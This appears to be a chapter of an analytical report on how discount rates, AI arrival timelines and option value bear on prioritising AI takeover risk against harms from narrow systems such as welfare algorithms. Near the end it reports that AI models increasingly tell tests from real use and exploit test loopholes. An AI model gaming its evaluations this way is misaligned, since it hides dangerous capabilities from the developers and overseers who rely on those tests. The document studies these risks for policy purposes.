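A separate document, Circular A-94, covers federal programmes and public investment. In *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, Vought (2025), director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), revoked the 2023 version in April 2025 and reinstated the 1992 version, which has a standard discount rate of 7%. The newer rates in OMB's *Discount Rates for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Federal Programs* (2026) don't replace that 7%. They apply to questions such as whether to lease or buy a building, not to regulation or the costs and benefits of public investment.

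The UK government has moved in the other direction, cutting its standard discount rate from 3.5% to 3% in the October 2026 budget. It updated HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013), its manual for judging public spending, the same day. University of York (2026) reports that ministers accepted 15 of Freeman and Groom's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, but doesn't specify whether the 1.5% rate for disaster protection was among them.

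| Country and use | Rate in force | Last change |
|---|---|---|
| US, regulation | 3% and 7% | February 2025 (2% before) |
| US, public investment | 7% | April 2025 |
| UK, standard projects | 3% | October 2026 (3.5% before) |

A loss in 20 years counts for 55% of its size at the British discount rate and 26% at the American rate of 7%. The two governments could therefore value the same safety programme very differently even if they agreed on everything about AI.

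### The weight of a loss with an uncertain date

These percentages apply when the arrival date is known. When only the yearly chance of arrival (h) is known, such as the 6% in the running example, an analyst has to calculate the weight of the loss for each possible arrival year and average the results.

The chance that transformative AI arrives in year n is h(1 − h)ⁿ⁻¹. A loss in that year has a weight of 1/(1 + r)ⁿ. Multiplying the two gives h/(1 + r) for the first year. Each later year contributes (1 − h)/(1 + r) times as much as the year before. A series that shrinks by a constant factor adds up to its first term divided by one minus that factor:

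h/(1 + r) ÷ [1 − (1 − h)/(1 + r)] = h/(h + r)

So a loss that could come in any year has an average weight of h/(h + r).

| Yearly chance of arrival (h) | r = 2% | r = 3% | r = 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| 6% | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| 20% | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.74 |

Discounting matters most to people who expect a long wait. At a 2% yearly chance, raising the discount rate from 2% to 7% cuts the weight by more than half, while at a 20% chance the same increase cuts it by less than a fifth. Someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's November forecast can almost ignore discounting, because a yearly chance of 30% or more gives a weight above 0.8 even at a 7% rate.

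Discounting a loss as if it were certain to arrive after the average wait gives it too little weight. With a 6% chance of arrival each year, the average wait is about 17 years. Discounting the loss over exactly that period gives a weight of 0.61 instead of 0.67 at a 3% discount rate, and 0.32 instead of 0.46 at 7%. Each further year of delay reduces the discounted loss by less than the year before, so the possibility of early arrival raises the average weight more than the possibility of late arrival lowers it.

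### Why the discount rate can cancel out

Suppose for now that narrow systems cause F units of harm a year until transformative AI arrives, and none afterwards. The chance that year n begins without transformative AI is (1 − h)ⁿ⁻¹, and the same kind of sum gives a discounted total of F/(h + r) for their harm. The expected loss from a catastrophe is pL when transformative AI arrives, so its discounted total is hpL/(h + r).

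Both totals have the same denominator, so r cancels from their ratio and the comparison depends only on F and hpL. In the running example, these are 10 and 30 units. The totals are 111 and 333 at a 3% discount rate, and 77 and 231 at 7%, so the expected loss from transformative AI is three times as large at both rates.

This happens because the two losses are spread over the same years. In every year before transformative AI arrives, people suffer 10 units of harm from narrow systems and face a risk of catastrophe with an expected harm of 30 units. Discounting shrinks both numbers for a given year by the same proportion. The catastrophe could come next year, and welfare agencies could still be making false accusations in 2040, so it would be wrong to treat all narrow-system harm as immediate and the catastrophe as distant.

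The same cancellation applies to the share of each loss that work can prevent, if both kinds of work take effect at the same time and last equally long. The cancellation fails if harm from narrow systems grows, or if it continues after transformative AI arrives. The table gives discounted totals for both cases, with h still at 6%.

| Discounted total, in units | r = 2% | r = 3% | r = 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
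| Transformative AI | 375 | 333 | 231 |
| Narrow systems, constant until arrival | 125 | 111 | 77 |
| Narrow systems, growing 5% a year until arrival | 303 | 233 | 120 |
| Narrow systems, constant and continuing forever unless there is a catastrophe | 481 | 322 | 140 |

If narrow-system harm continues forever, narrow systems rank first at a discount rate of 2%, but transformative AI ranks first at 3%. The lower rate favors narrow systems because more of their harm now falls in later years, although people usually associate low rates with concern for distant catastrophes. Narrow systems also rank first with 5% growth if the rate is below about 1%.

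Both assumptions are extreme. AI that changed civilisation would be unlikely to leave welfare algorithms causing exactly the same harm for centuries. If the harm instead grew by 20% a year, as in an earlier version of the example, the expected total would be infinite at all three discount rates. Such growth has to stop eventually, so anyone who assumes it also needs to estimate when.

The discount rate also stops cancelling if L includes later generations, because L then depends on r. Suppose a catastrophe costs 300 units every year forever. At 3%, that stream is worth 10,000 units on arrival, as in the running example, and hpL is 30. At 7%, it is worth about 4,300 units and hpL falls to 13, close to the 10 units of yearly harm from narrow systems. At 1%, hpL rises to 90. As the rate approaches zero, L grows without limit, unless the analyst allows for the chance that something else would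 have ended humanity. The dispute over pure time preference therefore matters much more for longtermists than for people who count only the present population.

Uncertainty about h causes a smaller departure. Suppose someone gives even odds to a 2% and a 20% yearly chance that transformative AI arrives. If she uses the average, 11%, transformative AI comes out 5.5 times as bad as narrow systems at any discount rate. But if she calculates the total harm from each under both values of h and then averages the totals, the ratio is only 2.4 at a discount rate of 2%, and about 3.3 at 7%. The ratio is lower because narrow systems have much longer to do harm if h is 2%. People with broad timelines should therefore calculate the totals for each possible value of h before averaging.

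### Uncertainty about the rate itself

Economists also disagree about r. Weitzman (1998) showed in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* that an analyst should average the weights their rates produce rather than the rates themselves.

Suppose the right discount rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. A loss of 100 units in 30 years counts as 74 units at 1% and 13 units at 7%. The average is 44, which is what a single rate of 2.8% would give. The same loss in 100 years counts as 37 units at 1% and about 0.1 at 7%. The average is 18.5, which matches a single rate of 1.7%, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% case. Discounting at 4%, halfway between the two rates, would value the loss in 100 years at 2 units instead of 18.5.

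This requires the uncertainty to be about a lasting rate. If the rate were randomly 1% or 7% each year, most long periods would contain a similar mix of both, and the effective rate would stay at about 3.9% however long the period. Freeman and Groom studied British consumption data going back to 1830. They found that ordinary swings in growth were too small and brief to justify a much lower rate for the distant future, but that the possibility of a lasting slowdown did justify one. They recommend 3% for the first 30 years, 2.5% for the next 45 and 2.25% for the 50 after that. A loss in 100 years would then count for 7.8% of its size, compared with 5.2% at a constant 3%.

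Weitzman's result has little effect over the periods in which most forecasters expect transformative AI. Over ten years, an even chance of a 1% or 7% discount rate is equivalent to a single rate of 3.5%, close to the 4% average. The result matters far more when the expected-loss argument counts future generations, because even a modest chance that the right rate is very low can then account for most of the total.

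### Why doubt about p should not go into r

Over one or two decades, plausible discount rates change the weight given to a future loss by roughly a factor of two. If transformative AI has a 6% chance of arriving each year, a loss on its arrival has an average weight of 0.75 at a 2% discount rate and 0.46 at 7%, relative to the same loss today. For a loss exactly 20 years away, the weights are 0.67 and 0.26. Disagreement about the probability of the loss can change the expected loss a hundredfold, because estimates run from below 1% to near certainty. Someone who accepted the 6% chance would need a discount rate of almost 600% a year to reduce the expected loss that much by discounting alone.

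Someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated might use a high discount rate, r, to be cautious about speculative claims, but this reduces the weight of later catastrophes far more than that of earlier ones. Lowering p from 5% to 2.5% halves the expected loss no matter when transformative AI arrives. Raising r from 3% to 12% also halves the overall weight, from 0.67 to 0.33, but it cuts the weight of a catastrophe next year by only 8% and that of one in 30 years by 92%. Doubting the arguments for AI takeover is no reason to treat those two dates so differently.

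The higher rate may not express her doubt. If she also applies it to harm from narrow systems, it cancels out in the simple case and the ranking stays the same. If she applies it only to transformative AI, she has in effect lowered her estimate of the danger without saying so, which makes her reasons harder for others to question.

Official discount rates have contained a similar confusion. The Treasury used to add 1% for catastrophic risk, which covered existential risk, individual deaths and the chance that a project would become obsolete. Freeman and Groom point out that nobody had specified how much was for each, and they recommend putting obsolescence into the estimate of a project's benefits. The existential part makes particularly little sense for AI safety work, since it would lower the value of preventing a catastrophe on the grounds that a catastrophe might happen.

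Doubt about whether the danger will still exist when transformative AI arrives works like a discount rate. Suppose that in each year before then, there is a 2% chance that researchers find a complete solution to misalignment and every developer adopts it. The longer transformative AI takes to arrive, the more likely it is that the danger has gone. With a 3% discount rate, including this chance lowers the weight of the catastrophe from 0.67 to about 0.54. The 2% is a forecast about alignment research, so it should reduce only the weight of a catastrophe from transformative AI, not that of harm from a welfare algorithm.

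## When the work has to start

Work on a later harm sometimes has to start first. Suppose a welfare agency plans to switch on a faulty algorithm in two years, and a six-month legal review would stop it. The review could wait 18 months. Suppose also that a much more dangerous system is 12 years away, and the only remedy is a treaty that takes 15 years to negotiate and enforce. Work on the treaty should have started three years ago. Urgency depends on when the harm will occur, how long the remedy takes, and whether people can still apply it later.

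In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord compares uncertainty about when AGI will arrive to the position of a town near a volcano. Some experts expect an eruption within a year, and others think it will take ten years or more. A year is too short to build earthworks that would divert the lava, so the town needs an evacuation plan. But if it prepares only that plan and the volcano does not erupt for a decade, it will have wasted time it could have used to build the earthworks.

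Work to reduce the harm that narrow systems already cause has no deadline of this kind. More people are harmed during each year of delay, but a fix in 2030 would still help everyone the system would have harmed afterwards. A method for controlling AI, however, may help nobody if it is developed after a takeover.

### Ord's five effects

In 2014 Ord wrote an essay for the Global Priorities Project, a research group, about when people should do work that reduces existential risk. He described one effect that favours later work and four that favour earlier work:

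- Nearsightedness favours waiting. The further away a threat is, the less people know about its form and how to prevent it. Someone could spend a decade making self-improving AI safer, then learn that another part of the problem mattered more or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway.
- Course setting favours starting early, because a community heading in the wrong direction wastes less if it turns sooner. It might be training specialists in one risk when it needs people who can work on several.
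- Self-improvement means a lasting gain in ability that needs little upkeep, such as a degree or political influence. People who get it earlier have more years to use it.
- Growth means work that increases the amount of work people can do later. Money invested at a few percent a year could buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. Ord thought an hour spent recruiting people early on might produce a hundred hours later, though a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.
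- Serial depth matters when work has stages that must follow one another, as builders must finish one floor of a skyscraper before they start the next. Adding people late doesn't help much. Ord was least sure of this effect, because the business examples he knew involved a couple of years at most.

Ord concluded that people should spend more of the next decade on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave more of the research on specific risks until later. He thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that work on growth or course setting could be worth ten times as much. These were guesses, and he wanted someone to build quantitative models.

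He also allowed for some early research, which could show whether a risk was credible, win academic respect for the subject, or give a new movement something concrete to show donors. He valued it more for those effects on direction and growth than for any direct reduction in risk.

### What has changed since 2014

Ord based his schedule on most of the risk from AI being 25 to 35 years away. That estimate came from a survey of 174 experts, whose median answer was a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. The corresponding date among leading AI researchers was 2050.

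Ord's median for transformative AI is now 2038, which is hardly different from the earlier date, although that date was for a somewhat different event. But 12 of the intervening years have passed, including the decade he set aside mainly for growth and course setting, which ended in 2024. By his own reasoning, specific research should now get a larger share of the effort.

The essay also treated the survey's median as the amount of time available. Even in 2014, a median of 2040 left some chance that AI would arrive much earlier.

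Nearsightedness, the difficulty of foreseeing which work will turn out to be useful, is probably a weaker reason to wait than it was in 2014. Researchers can now test safety methods on language models, which did not exist then in their current form and may resemble the first transformative systems. Nearsightedness could become a strong reason to wait again if transformative AI needs a different technique, because much of the work on language models might be wasted.

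The argument from growth has changed most. Suppose someone can use a resource now or let it grow for a year at rate g. Growth multiplies it by 1 + g, but the chance that transformative AI has not arrived by then is only 1 − h. Waiting is better if (1 + g)(1 − h) is greater than 1, which means g must exceed h/(1 − h). In the running example, h is 6%, so the resource has to grow by more than about 6.4% a year. If h is 20%, it has to grow by more than 25%.

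Money earning 3% a year grows too slowly in both cases. According to Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), effective altruism, a movement that supports much of the work on AI risk, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. That is fast enough at 6%, but at 20% it breaks even only at the top of that range. Growth also slows once a movement has reached the people most likely to join.

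This rule assumes that the hundredth grant does as much good as the first. If returns diminish, a funder has reason to spread spending over time. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* presents a model in which funders should together spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and up to 35% in some cases. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* presents another, in which the best rate never exceeds 5% a year, even on an aggressive timeline, but says that this model is not correct. Both models favour faster spending when timelines are shorter, but their rates differ too much to give a funder a reliable figure.

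### The chance of finishing too late

If transformative AI has a constant chance h of arriving each year, the chance that it arrives before an n-year project ends is 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ.

| Length of project | h = 2% | h = 6% | h = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1% | 3% | 11% |
| 2 years | 4% | 12% | 36% |
| 5 years | 10% | 27% | 67% |
| 10 years | 18% | 46% | 89% |

Some people treat h as a continuous rate and use 1 − e⁻⁵ʰ for a five-year project. That gives 26% and 63% instead of 27% and 67%, a difference too small to affect most decisions.

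In *Broad Timelines*, Ord applied this reasoning to writing a book. He allowed about five years to plan it, find a publisher, write it, and wait for it to come out and then, over another year or more, to influence anyone. He gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving in that time, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. He once thought there was no time for another book, but now considers that a mistake.

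The book keeps 73% of its value in the running example and 33% if h is 20%. The AI Futures Project's November forecast implies a range for h that includes 40%. If h stayed at 40% for five years, the book would keep only 8%. Ord's conclusion is sound on his timeline, but someone who accepts the November forecast should probably write something shorter.

A slow project can make up for this risk by doing more good when it succeeds. To match a one-year project, a five-year project has to be 1.3 times as valuable if h is 6%, 2.4 times if h is 20%, and 7.7 times if h is 40%. Ord told Wiblin that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its expected value and still be the better choice if it would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good. Todd thinks people can get about ten times more leverage by building up their careers, organisations or movements first, even though they may end up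 acting too late.

A tenfold advantage would be enough in all three cases, but it is hard to know in advance which projects have one. Ord's examples include his book *The Precipice* and Giving What We Can, which he co-founded in 2009 to encourage donations to effective charities and which more than 10,000 people have joined. These are successes from his own career, and most new books and organisations achieve far less. He estimates more cautiously that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time after they allow for transformative AI.

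Ord also warns against choosing a project to avoid regret. A researcher whose five-year project becomes obsolete in its fourth year will feel foolish, but she may still have made the right choice given what she knew.

Work that finishes late may still have some value. The newsletter Multiplier recommends thinking about when the most important decisions will be made, since many of them may come after transformative AI arrives. Greenblatt, who gives even odds that AI research will be fully automated by March 2031, places 40% of the importance of those decisions after 2036. If a late project keeps a quarter of its value and h is 20%, a five-year project retains about half of its expected value instead of a third.

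### Forethought's model of leverage

Work that finishes in time may still do more good on one timeline than on another. Leverage is how much good a unit of effort does if a particular timeline is correct. To choose between projects, a funder would multiply each project's leverage on each timeline by that timeline's probability.

In January 2026, the research organisation Forethought compared scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It separated two ways of improving the long-term future, which are raising the chance of avoiding an AI takeover (S) and raising the value of the future without a takeover (V). If a takeover leaves nothing of value, the expected value of the future is S × V.

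- Takeover impact comes from raising S. Its size is the increase in S multiplied by V.
- Trajectory impact comes from raising V, for example by preventing an AI-assisted coup. Its size is the increase in V multiplied by S.

A person who wants to prevent a takeover therefore has to consider what kind of future she would be saving. If that future would probably be a dictatorship, preventing the takeover is worth less. Forethought's two authors each estimated V as the chance of reaching a nearly ideal future, by multiplying the chances of avoiding four kinds of failure. These are one author's estimates:

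| Chance of avoiding the failure | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people control nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 75% |
| Another catastrophe, such as war or a pandemic | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| Too few people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% |
| Poor reflection or failed bargaining between values | 50% | 55% | 40% |
| Product (V) | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Forethought gives the last product as 0.14, but the percentages multiply to 0.16. The error doesn't change the order.

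The middle date does best because the authors see different dangers in earlier and later dates. If AI research is automated by 2027, progress afterwards may be so fast that a few people can seize power before institutions react. By 2045, China is more likely to lead in AI, and the authors think extreme concentration of power is more likely under Chinese than American leadership.

V is 29% higher for 2035 than for 2027 by this author's estimates, and 54% higher by the other author's. Forethought summarises these figures as 30–50%. Lowering the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point on the 2035 timeline would therefore do as much good as lowering it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points on the 2027 timeline.

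The two authors' ratios agree more closely than the estimates behind them. The second author puts V for 2027 at 0.044, about a fifth of the first author's figure, mainly because he gives a 16% chance of good enough values while his co-author gives 57%. The first author describes her numbers for three of the four failures as guesses she can't easily explain, and the second is particularly unsure of one of his. They add that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put 2027 ahead. The 30–50% figure is too unreliable to base a career decision on. The more useful result is that reducing the risk of takeover is worth more when the future it protects is better.

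That result matters less to someone who counts only people alive now. For her, preventing a takeover that would kill everyone is worth roughly the same in 2027 as in 2035, so she would mostly compare how much she could lower the risk on each timeline.

Forethought's advice depends on what a person has to offer. Researchers and policymakers who already know the field well can start work immediately, and Forethought thinks they can probably reduce the risk enough on short timelines to make up for the lower V. It advises funders to concentrate on scenarios closer to 2035. If AI research is automated by 2027, there will be too few trained people and established projects to absorb tens of billions of dollars. On a longer timeline, funders can build up organisations gradually and may eventually be able to pay for large numbers of human-level AI researchers.

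People trying to improve how well the future goes if there is no takeover should focus on even later dates, such as 2045. The authors expect a takeover to be less likely on long timelines, since progress would probably be slower and more people would have worked on safety, so this work is more likely to matter. They are unsure whether it would also be easier on those timelines.

The note leaves out how likely each scenario is, and forecasts have changed since January. By November, members of the AI Futures Project expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. A funder who agrees with them might reasonably favour the 2027 scenario despite its lower leverage, but anything she funds for it has to produce results within about a year.

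### The case for acting on short timelines

Many people who work on AI risk think they should give early arrival more weight than its probability alone would justify, partly because it is neglected. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued for preferring earlier work and risks that might come early, all else being equal. His reasons were that nobody knows when each risk will arrive, that extra work has diminishing returns, and that more people will work on these risks later.

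Suppose, for example, that 100 researchers will have worked on safety if transformative AI comes early, and 1,000 if it comes late. If the value of an extra researcher is inversely proportional to the number already working, she does ten times as much good if it comes early. Even if early arrival has only a 20% chance, preparing for it does 2.5 times as much expected good as preparing for late arrival.

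The conditions of an early arrival are also easier to predict. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, people already know roughly which companies, techniques and governments will matter. By 2035, as Ord points out, the leading companies may have gone bankrupt, China may have overtaken the US in making chips, and public opinion may have changed completely. This is nearsightedness again, but here it favours preparing now for early arrival.

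The last main reason is that people who prepare for early arrival and are wrong can still prepare for a later date, but people who prepare for late arrival can't go back if it comes early. If a team gives even odds to arrival in 8 or 16 years, it could spend the first 8 years preparing for the earlier date and, if nothing happened, still have 8 years to prepare for the later one. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* applies this reasoning to AI and suggests that people may be underinvesting in early arrival, even if it is unlikely, because there will be no time to address it later.

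The team's plan works only if the later work fits into 8 years. Forethought points out that some work for long timelines loses value if it is delayed, such as building an AI safety community in China and supporting candidates for junior political offices who may later reach senior ones. This is Ord's serial depth, which also affects research. If a safe design depended on a series of philosophical discoveries, each needing the one before, a large team starting in the eighth year might not be able to catch up.

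Another reply to the argument from neglectedness is that it depends on who is neglecting what. Ord thinks governments give far too little attention to the chance that transformative AI arrives early, while specialists in AI risk already hedge strongly against it and may be betting on it. If he is right, a civil servant should do more to prepare for short timelines, but the next researcher to enter the field may do more good on a project for the 2030s. Ord admits that he doesn't know how the whole field divides its work, so the advice for researchers is less certain.

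Being able to predict an outcome is useful only if people can still change it. If transformative AI arrived within a year, hardly anyone outside the leading companies and a few government offices could do much about it. A student might do more good by preparing for a later date, even if she considers it less likely.

How dangerous someone thinks AI is can also change which arrival date she should prepare for. If she thinks the overall risk is low, most of it may come from AI arriving unusually early and catching developers unprepared, so she should concentrate on that case. If she thinks early arrival means almost certain disaster, she may do more good by preparing for a late arrival, when disaster could still be avoided.

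Multiplier works through an example in which leverage reverses the answer. Someone is deciding whether to start a two-year master's degree in public policy in January 2027. She would do no useful work while studying, but the degree would make her 40% more effective from 2029 to 2036 and have no effect afterwards.

By Greenblatt's estimates, 15% of the importance of decisions about AI falls before 2029 and 45% between 2029 and 2036. Going straight to work gives her 15 + 45 = 60 points up to 2036, while the degree gives her slightly more, 1.4 × 45 = 63. Multiplier counts her work before 2029 as three times as effective, because fewer people will be working on the problem and it will be easier to target. This raises the total for going straight to work to 3 × 15 + 45 = 90 points, while the degree stays at 63.

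The threefold weight came from an internal survey that had asked a slightly different question, and Multiplier warns that it may be completely wrong. But the weight only has to exceed 1.2 for the degree to be the worse choice. The conclusion is more sensitive to the 40% gain in effectiveness from the degree. If the degree doubled her effectiveness instead, the two options would be equal even with the threefold weight.

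### Timing work on narrow systems

Work on narrow systems can often start reducing harm within months. Police in West Fargo avoided a wrongful arrest by declining to act on a face match alone, and another department could adopt that practice within weeks. A fix that takes six months has a 3% chance of coming too late if h is 6%, and an 11% chance if h is 20%.

Other work on narrow systems is slow. Training inspectors for welfare algorithms might take five years, and it would then have the same 27% or 67% chance of finishing too late as a five-year project on transformative AI. Short timelines are a reason to prefer quick projects in both areas.

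The benefits of narrow-system work may also stop when transformative AI arrives, because the agency might replace its software or the catastrophe might happen. Ord expects plans that mature after that point to be significantly disrupted. If h is 6%, a fix that starts working now has an average of about 17 years before transformative AI arrives. If h is 20%, it has an average of five. The medians are lower, at about 11 years and 3 years, because a few very long waits raise the averages.

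Suppose a fix prevents 3 units of harm a year until transformative AI arrives. Without discounting, it prevents an expected 50 units if the chance of arrival each year is 6%, and 15 units if the chance is 20%. A fix that costs 20 units is therefore worth funding only at 6%, while one that costs 5 units is worth funding at either rate.

Some benefits of work on narrow AI harms would last longer. A woman spared a wrongful arrest keeps her home and her job, and a court ruling on face matches might also apply to later systems. Some welfare agencies and their software might stay in place for years after transformative AI arrives. The estimates of 50 and 15 units are therefore probably too low, especially if AI changes institutions slowly.

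Raising h from 6% to 20% cuts the expected benefit of this fix by 70%. It cuts the value of a five-year safety project by 55%, but of a one-year project by only 15%, because safety work pays off when transformative AI arrives. Shorter timelines therefore favour quick safety work most, and weaken the case for an expensive welfare fix more than for a cheap one.

If the same staff have to do both jobs, they should often do the shorter one first. Suppose they could fix a welfare algorithm in six months or complete a safety project in five years, and h is 6%. Doing the fix first delays the safety project by six months and reduces its expected value by about 3%. Doing the safety project first delays the fix by five years and reduces its expected value by 27%. The staff should start with the fix unless the safety project is worth about nine times as much. But another algorithm will always need fixing,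 and ten six-month fixes would delay the safety project by five years and reduce its expected value by 27%.

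## Acting now or waiting for better evidence

Work on narrow systems is quicker to finish. It may also deserve to go first because people could know much more about transformative AI in a year or two, and money spent before then may go to the wrong remedy. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues make a similar case in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They accept that a superintelligent AI could cause human extinction but think this very unlikely. Researchers have already documented harms such as intrusive face recognition and proposed solutions, whereas forecasts of advanced AI get less useful the further ahead they reach. Richards and colleagues would let some research on extinction continue, but they object to making it a global priority now because they expect people to see the danger becoming credible before it arrives.

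Some people who favor waiting compare AI to an asteroid strike, which could also end humanity but is so improbable that governments spend little on preventing it. This comparison is weaker than the rest of their case. Astronomers can often calculate an asteroid's path years ahead, so governments that spend little on deflection may still have time to change their minds. Nobody can predict the arrival of transformative AI in this way, so waiting is safe only if some other warning comes in time.

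### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out how to compare two choices when only one of them can be undone. For example, a government that leaves a valley wild can still dam it later, but a government that builds the dam can't get the valley back if it then learns that the valley was worth more. Besides the construction cost, building now therefore means losing the chance to act on what the government learns. Even a government that cares only about average results should count this loss.

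Option value is the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. Waiting has option value only if the decision-maker might learn something that could change the decision. For example, a government considering a dam gains no option value by waiting a year if it will know no more by then, or if it would build the dam whatever it learned.

Both sides of the AI dispute can use this reasoning. A sceptic can point out that money spent on a useless safety programme can't be recovered, and that a bad law may be hard to repeal. But a catastrophe is irreversible too, and it could happen while people wait. Whether waiting is better depends on how much people would learn from it and how likely the catastrophe is to come first.

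### An example of waiting a year

Suppose a measure costs 10 units and saves 100 units if the danger from transformative AI is real, and there is a 20% chance that it is. Taking the measure now gains 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 units on average.

The public body could instead wait a year. If it then knew for certain whether the danger was real, it would pay for the measure only if it was. That would gain 90 units in 20% of cases and nothing otherwise, for an average of 18. But the measure is useless if transformative AI arrives during the year. With a 6% chance of that (h), waiting gains 0.94 × 18, or 16.9 units, which is still much better than the 10 from acting now. If the body learns nothing during the year, it faces the same decision as before and gains only 0.94 × 10, or 9.4 units.

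Partial learning falls between these cases. Suppose there is a chance q that the year gives a decisive answer, and that otherwise the body learns nothing. Waiting then gains (1 − h)(10 + 8q). The 8 is the average saving from a decisive answer, which spares the body a useless payment of 10 units in 80% of cases. Waiting pays when the result is more than the 10 units from acting now:

| Yearly chance of arrival (h) | Gain from waiting, certain answer | Gain from waiting, nothing learned | Chance of a decisive answer (q) needed |
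|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17.6 | 9.8 | 3% |
| 6% | 16.9 | 9.4 | 8% |
| 20% | 14.4 | 8.0 | 31% |
| 40% | 10.8 | 6.0 | 83% |

On Ord's timeline, even a modest chance of learning something decisive justifies waiting a year on this measure. If h, the yearly chance that transformative AI arrives, is above about 44%, waiting is never worthwhile, even if it would certainly settle the question. The AI Futures Project's November forecast implies a yearly chance of roughly 30–60%, so anyone who accepts it would rarely have good reason to wait.

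These figures apply only if the measure works as soon as the body pays for it. If it takes years to have an effect, waiting is more dangerous than the table shows.

The cost of the measure also matters, because finding out first saves little if the measure is cheap. If it cost 1 unit instead of 10, acting now would gain 19 units, and waiting for a certain answer would gain 18.6 at an h of 6%. Acting now is also slightly better if the body can undo the measure and recover all its money on learning that there is no danger. It then gains 17.5 units by acting now and 16.9 by waiting.

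Someone who thinks there is only a 5% chance that the danger is real should not use 10 units on the measure today, because she would lose 5 on average. If she waited until she knew for certain whether the danger was real, she would gain 4.2 on average. She therefore has good reason to postpone the measure and keep looking for evidence.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that postponing transparency and accountability rules for lack of strong evidence is counterproductive. Such rules are often cheap and can produce the missing evidence, which favours adopting them early. The paper also mentions Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford University centre, who said there wasn't enough evidence of AI discrimination to justify new policy. Demands for more evidence can therefore also delay work on the harms of narrow systems, even though people usually consider these harms well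 documented.

### Adopting a technology while learning about its harms

In the example above, waiting means delaying a safety measure, but it can also mean delaying AI itself. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) presents an economic model of how fast society should adopt a technology that may turn out to be disastrous.

Each sector of the model economy can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. If a disaster happens, every sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology is, and some can't switch back. Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. The planner cares only about average results and lets a sector adopt the new technology once the extra output today exceeds the expected loss from a disaster, including the loss from being unable to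 switch back.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% initial chance that a disaster is coming. If it is, it arrives after 20 years on average and does damage worth one to five times a sector's output. Half of the sectors using the new technology can't stop using it. On these assumptions, the chance that a disaster is still to come falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and 3% after 40.

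The old technology improves by 2% a year. If the new one improves by 2.6%, the best plan takes about 40 years to extend it to every sector. If it improves by 3.8%, the plan takes almost 60 years, but adoption starts sooner. By their formula, the first sectors adopt the new technology after about 9 years instead of 18.

Faster improvement can justify adopting a technology later, for two reasons. A more capable technology does more damage if a disaster happens, and losing a few years of its benefits matters less if they will keep growing for a very long time. This holds only when the damage is greater than the technology's benefits. When the damage is small, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

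In this model, private companies would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A government could correct this by taxing the technology's use or by keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk looked low enough.

Acemoglu and Lensman warn that their conclusions depend on their assumptions, and that the right values for these are hugely uncertain. The most important assumption here is that a year without disaster is evidence that the technology is safe. This is reasonable for a tool already in wide use. But if today's models aren't capable of taking over, another year without a takeover is weak evidence about the safety of future models that are.

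Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, questions this model's assumption that evidence builds up over time even if nobody uses the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, where harms show up only once people use the technology.

Suppose a tool brings 10 units of benefit in each of two periods, and has a 30% chance of being harmful, in which case it also does 40 units of damage per period. Using it for one period loses 2 units on average. But if full use reveals whether it is harmful, and people can then withdraw it, the second period is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 units on average. Trying the tool therefore gains 5 units overall, ignoring discounting, while studying it without using it would teach them nothing.

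Gans finds that if people can't withdraw the tool, the prospect of learning makes an optimistic planner more cautious, while a mildly pessimistic one may find a limited trial worthwhile.

Gans's argument for early use suits many narrow systems. A welfare agency can switch off a faulty algorithm, and some faults appear only when real people make claims. But early use helps only if someone acts on the faults it exposes, and Australian ministers failed to do that with Robodebt. The argument fails for a system that might take over, because people could no longer withdraw it by the time they learned it was harmful.

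### Whether the evidence will come in time

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of the science written for governments, says they face an "evidence dilemma". Measures based on limited evidence may be ineffective or unnecessary, but if governments wait for strong evidence, a sudden leap in what AI can do might leave them unprepared or make prevention impossible.

The next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), contains an example of the first danger. Some rules depend on how much computing power a developer used to train a model, but developers have since improved their models by letting them use more computing power while answering, which these rules don't count. Waiting is also risky because major laws typically take years to pass, while the best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month. If a government waits for strong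 evidence before drafting a law, that evidence will be about older systems by the time the law takes effect.

Bengio and colleagues also found that safety tests had become less reliable. More models could distinguish tests from real use, and more exploited loopholes in the tests. Developers might therefore miss a dangerous capability before release, which reduces the value of waiting for better evidence.

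Suppose a year of testing would give a warning in 80% of cases where the danger is real and a false warning in 30% of cases where it isn't. If the tests gave no warning, the chance of danger would fall from 20% to about 7%. The measure in the example is worth taking only if that chance is above 10%, so the body would drop it. If h is 6%, waiting for these tests gains 11.3 units, slightly more than acting now.

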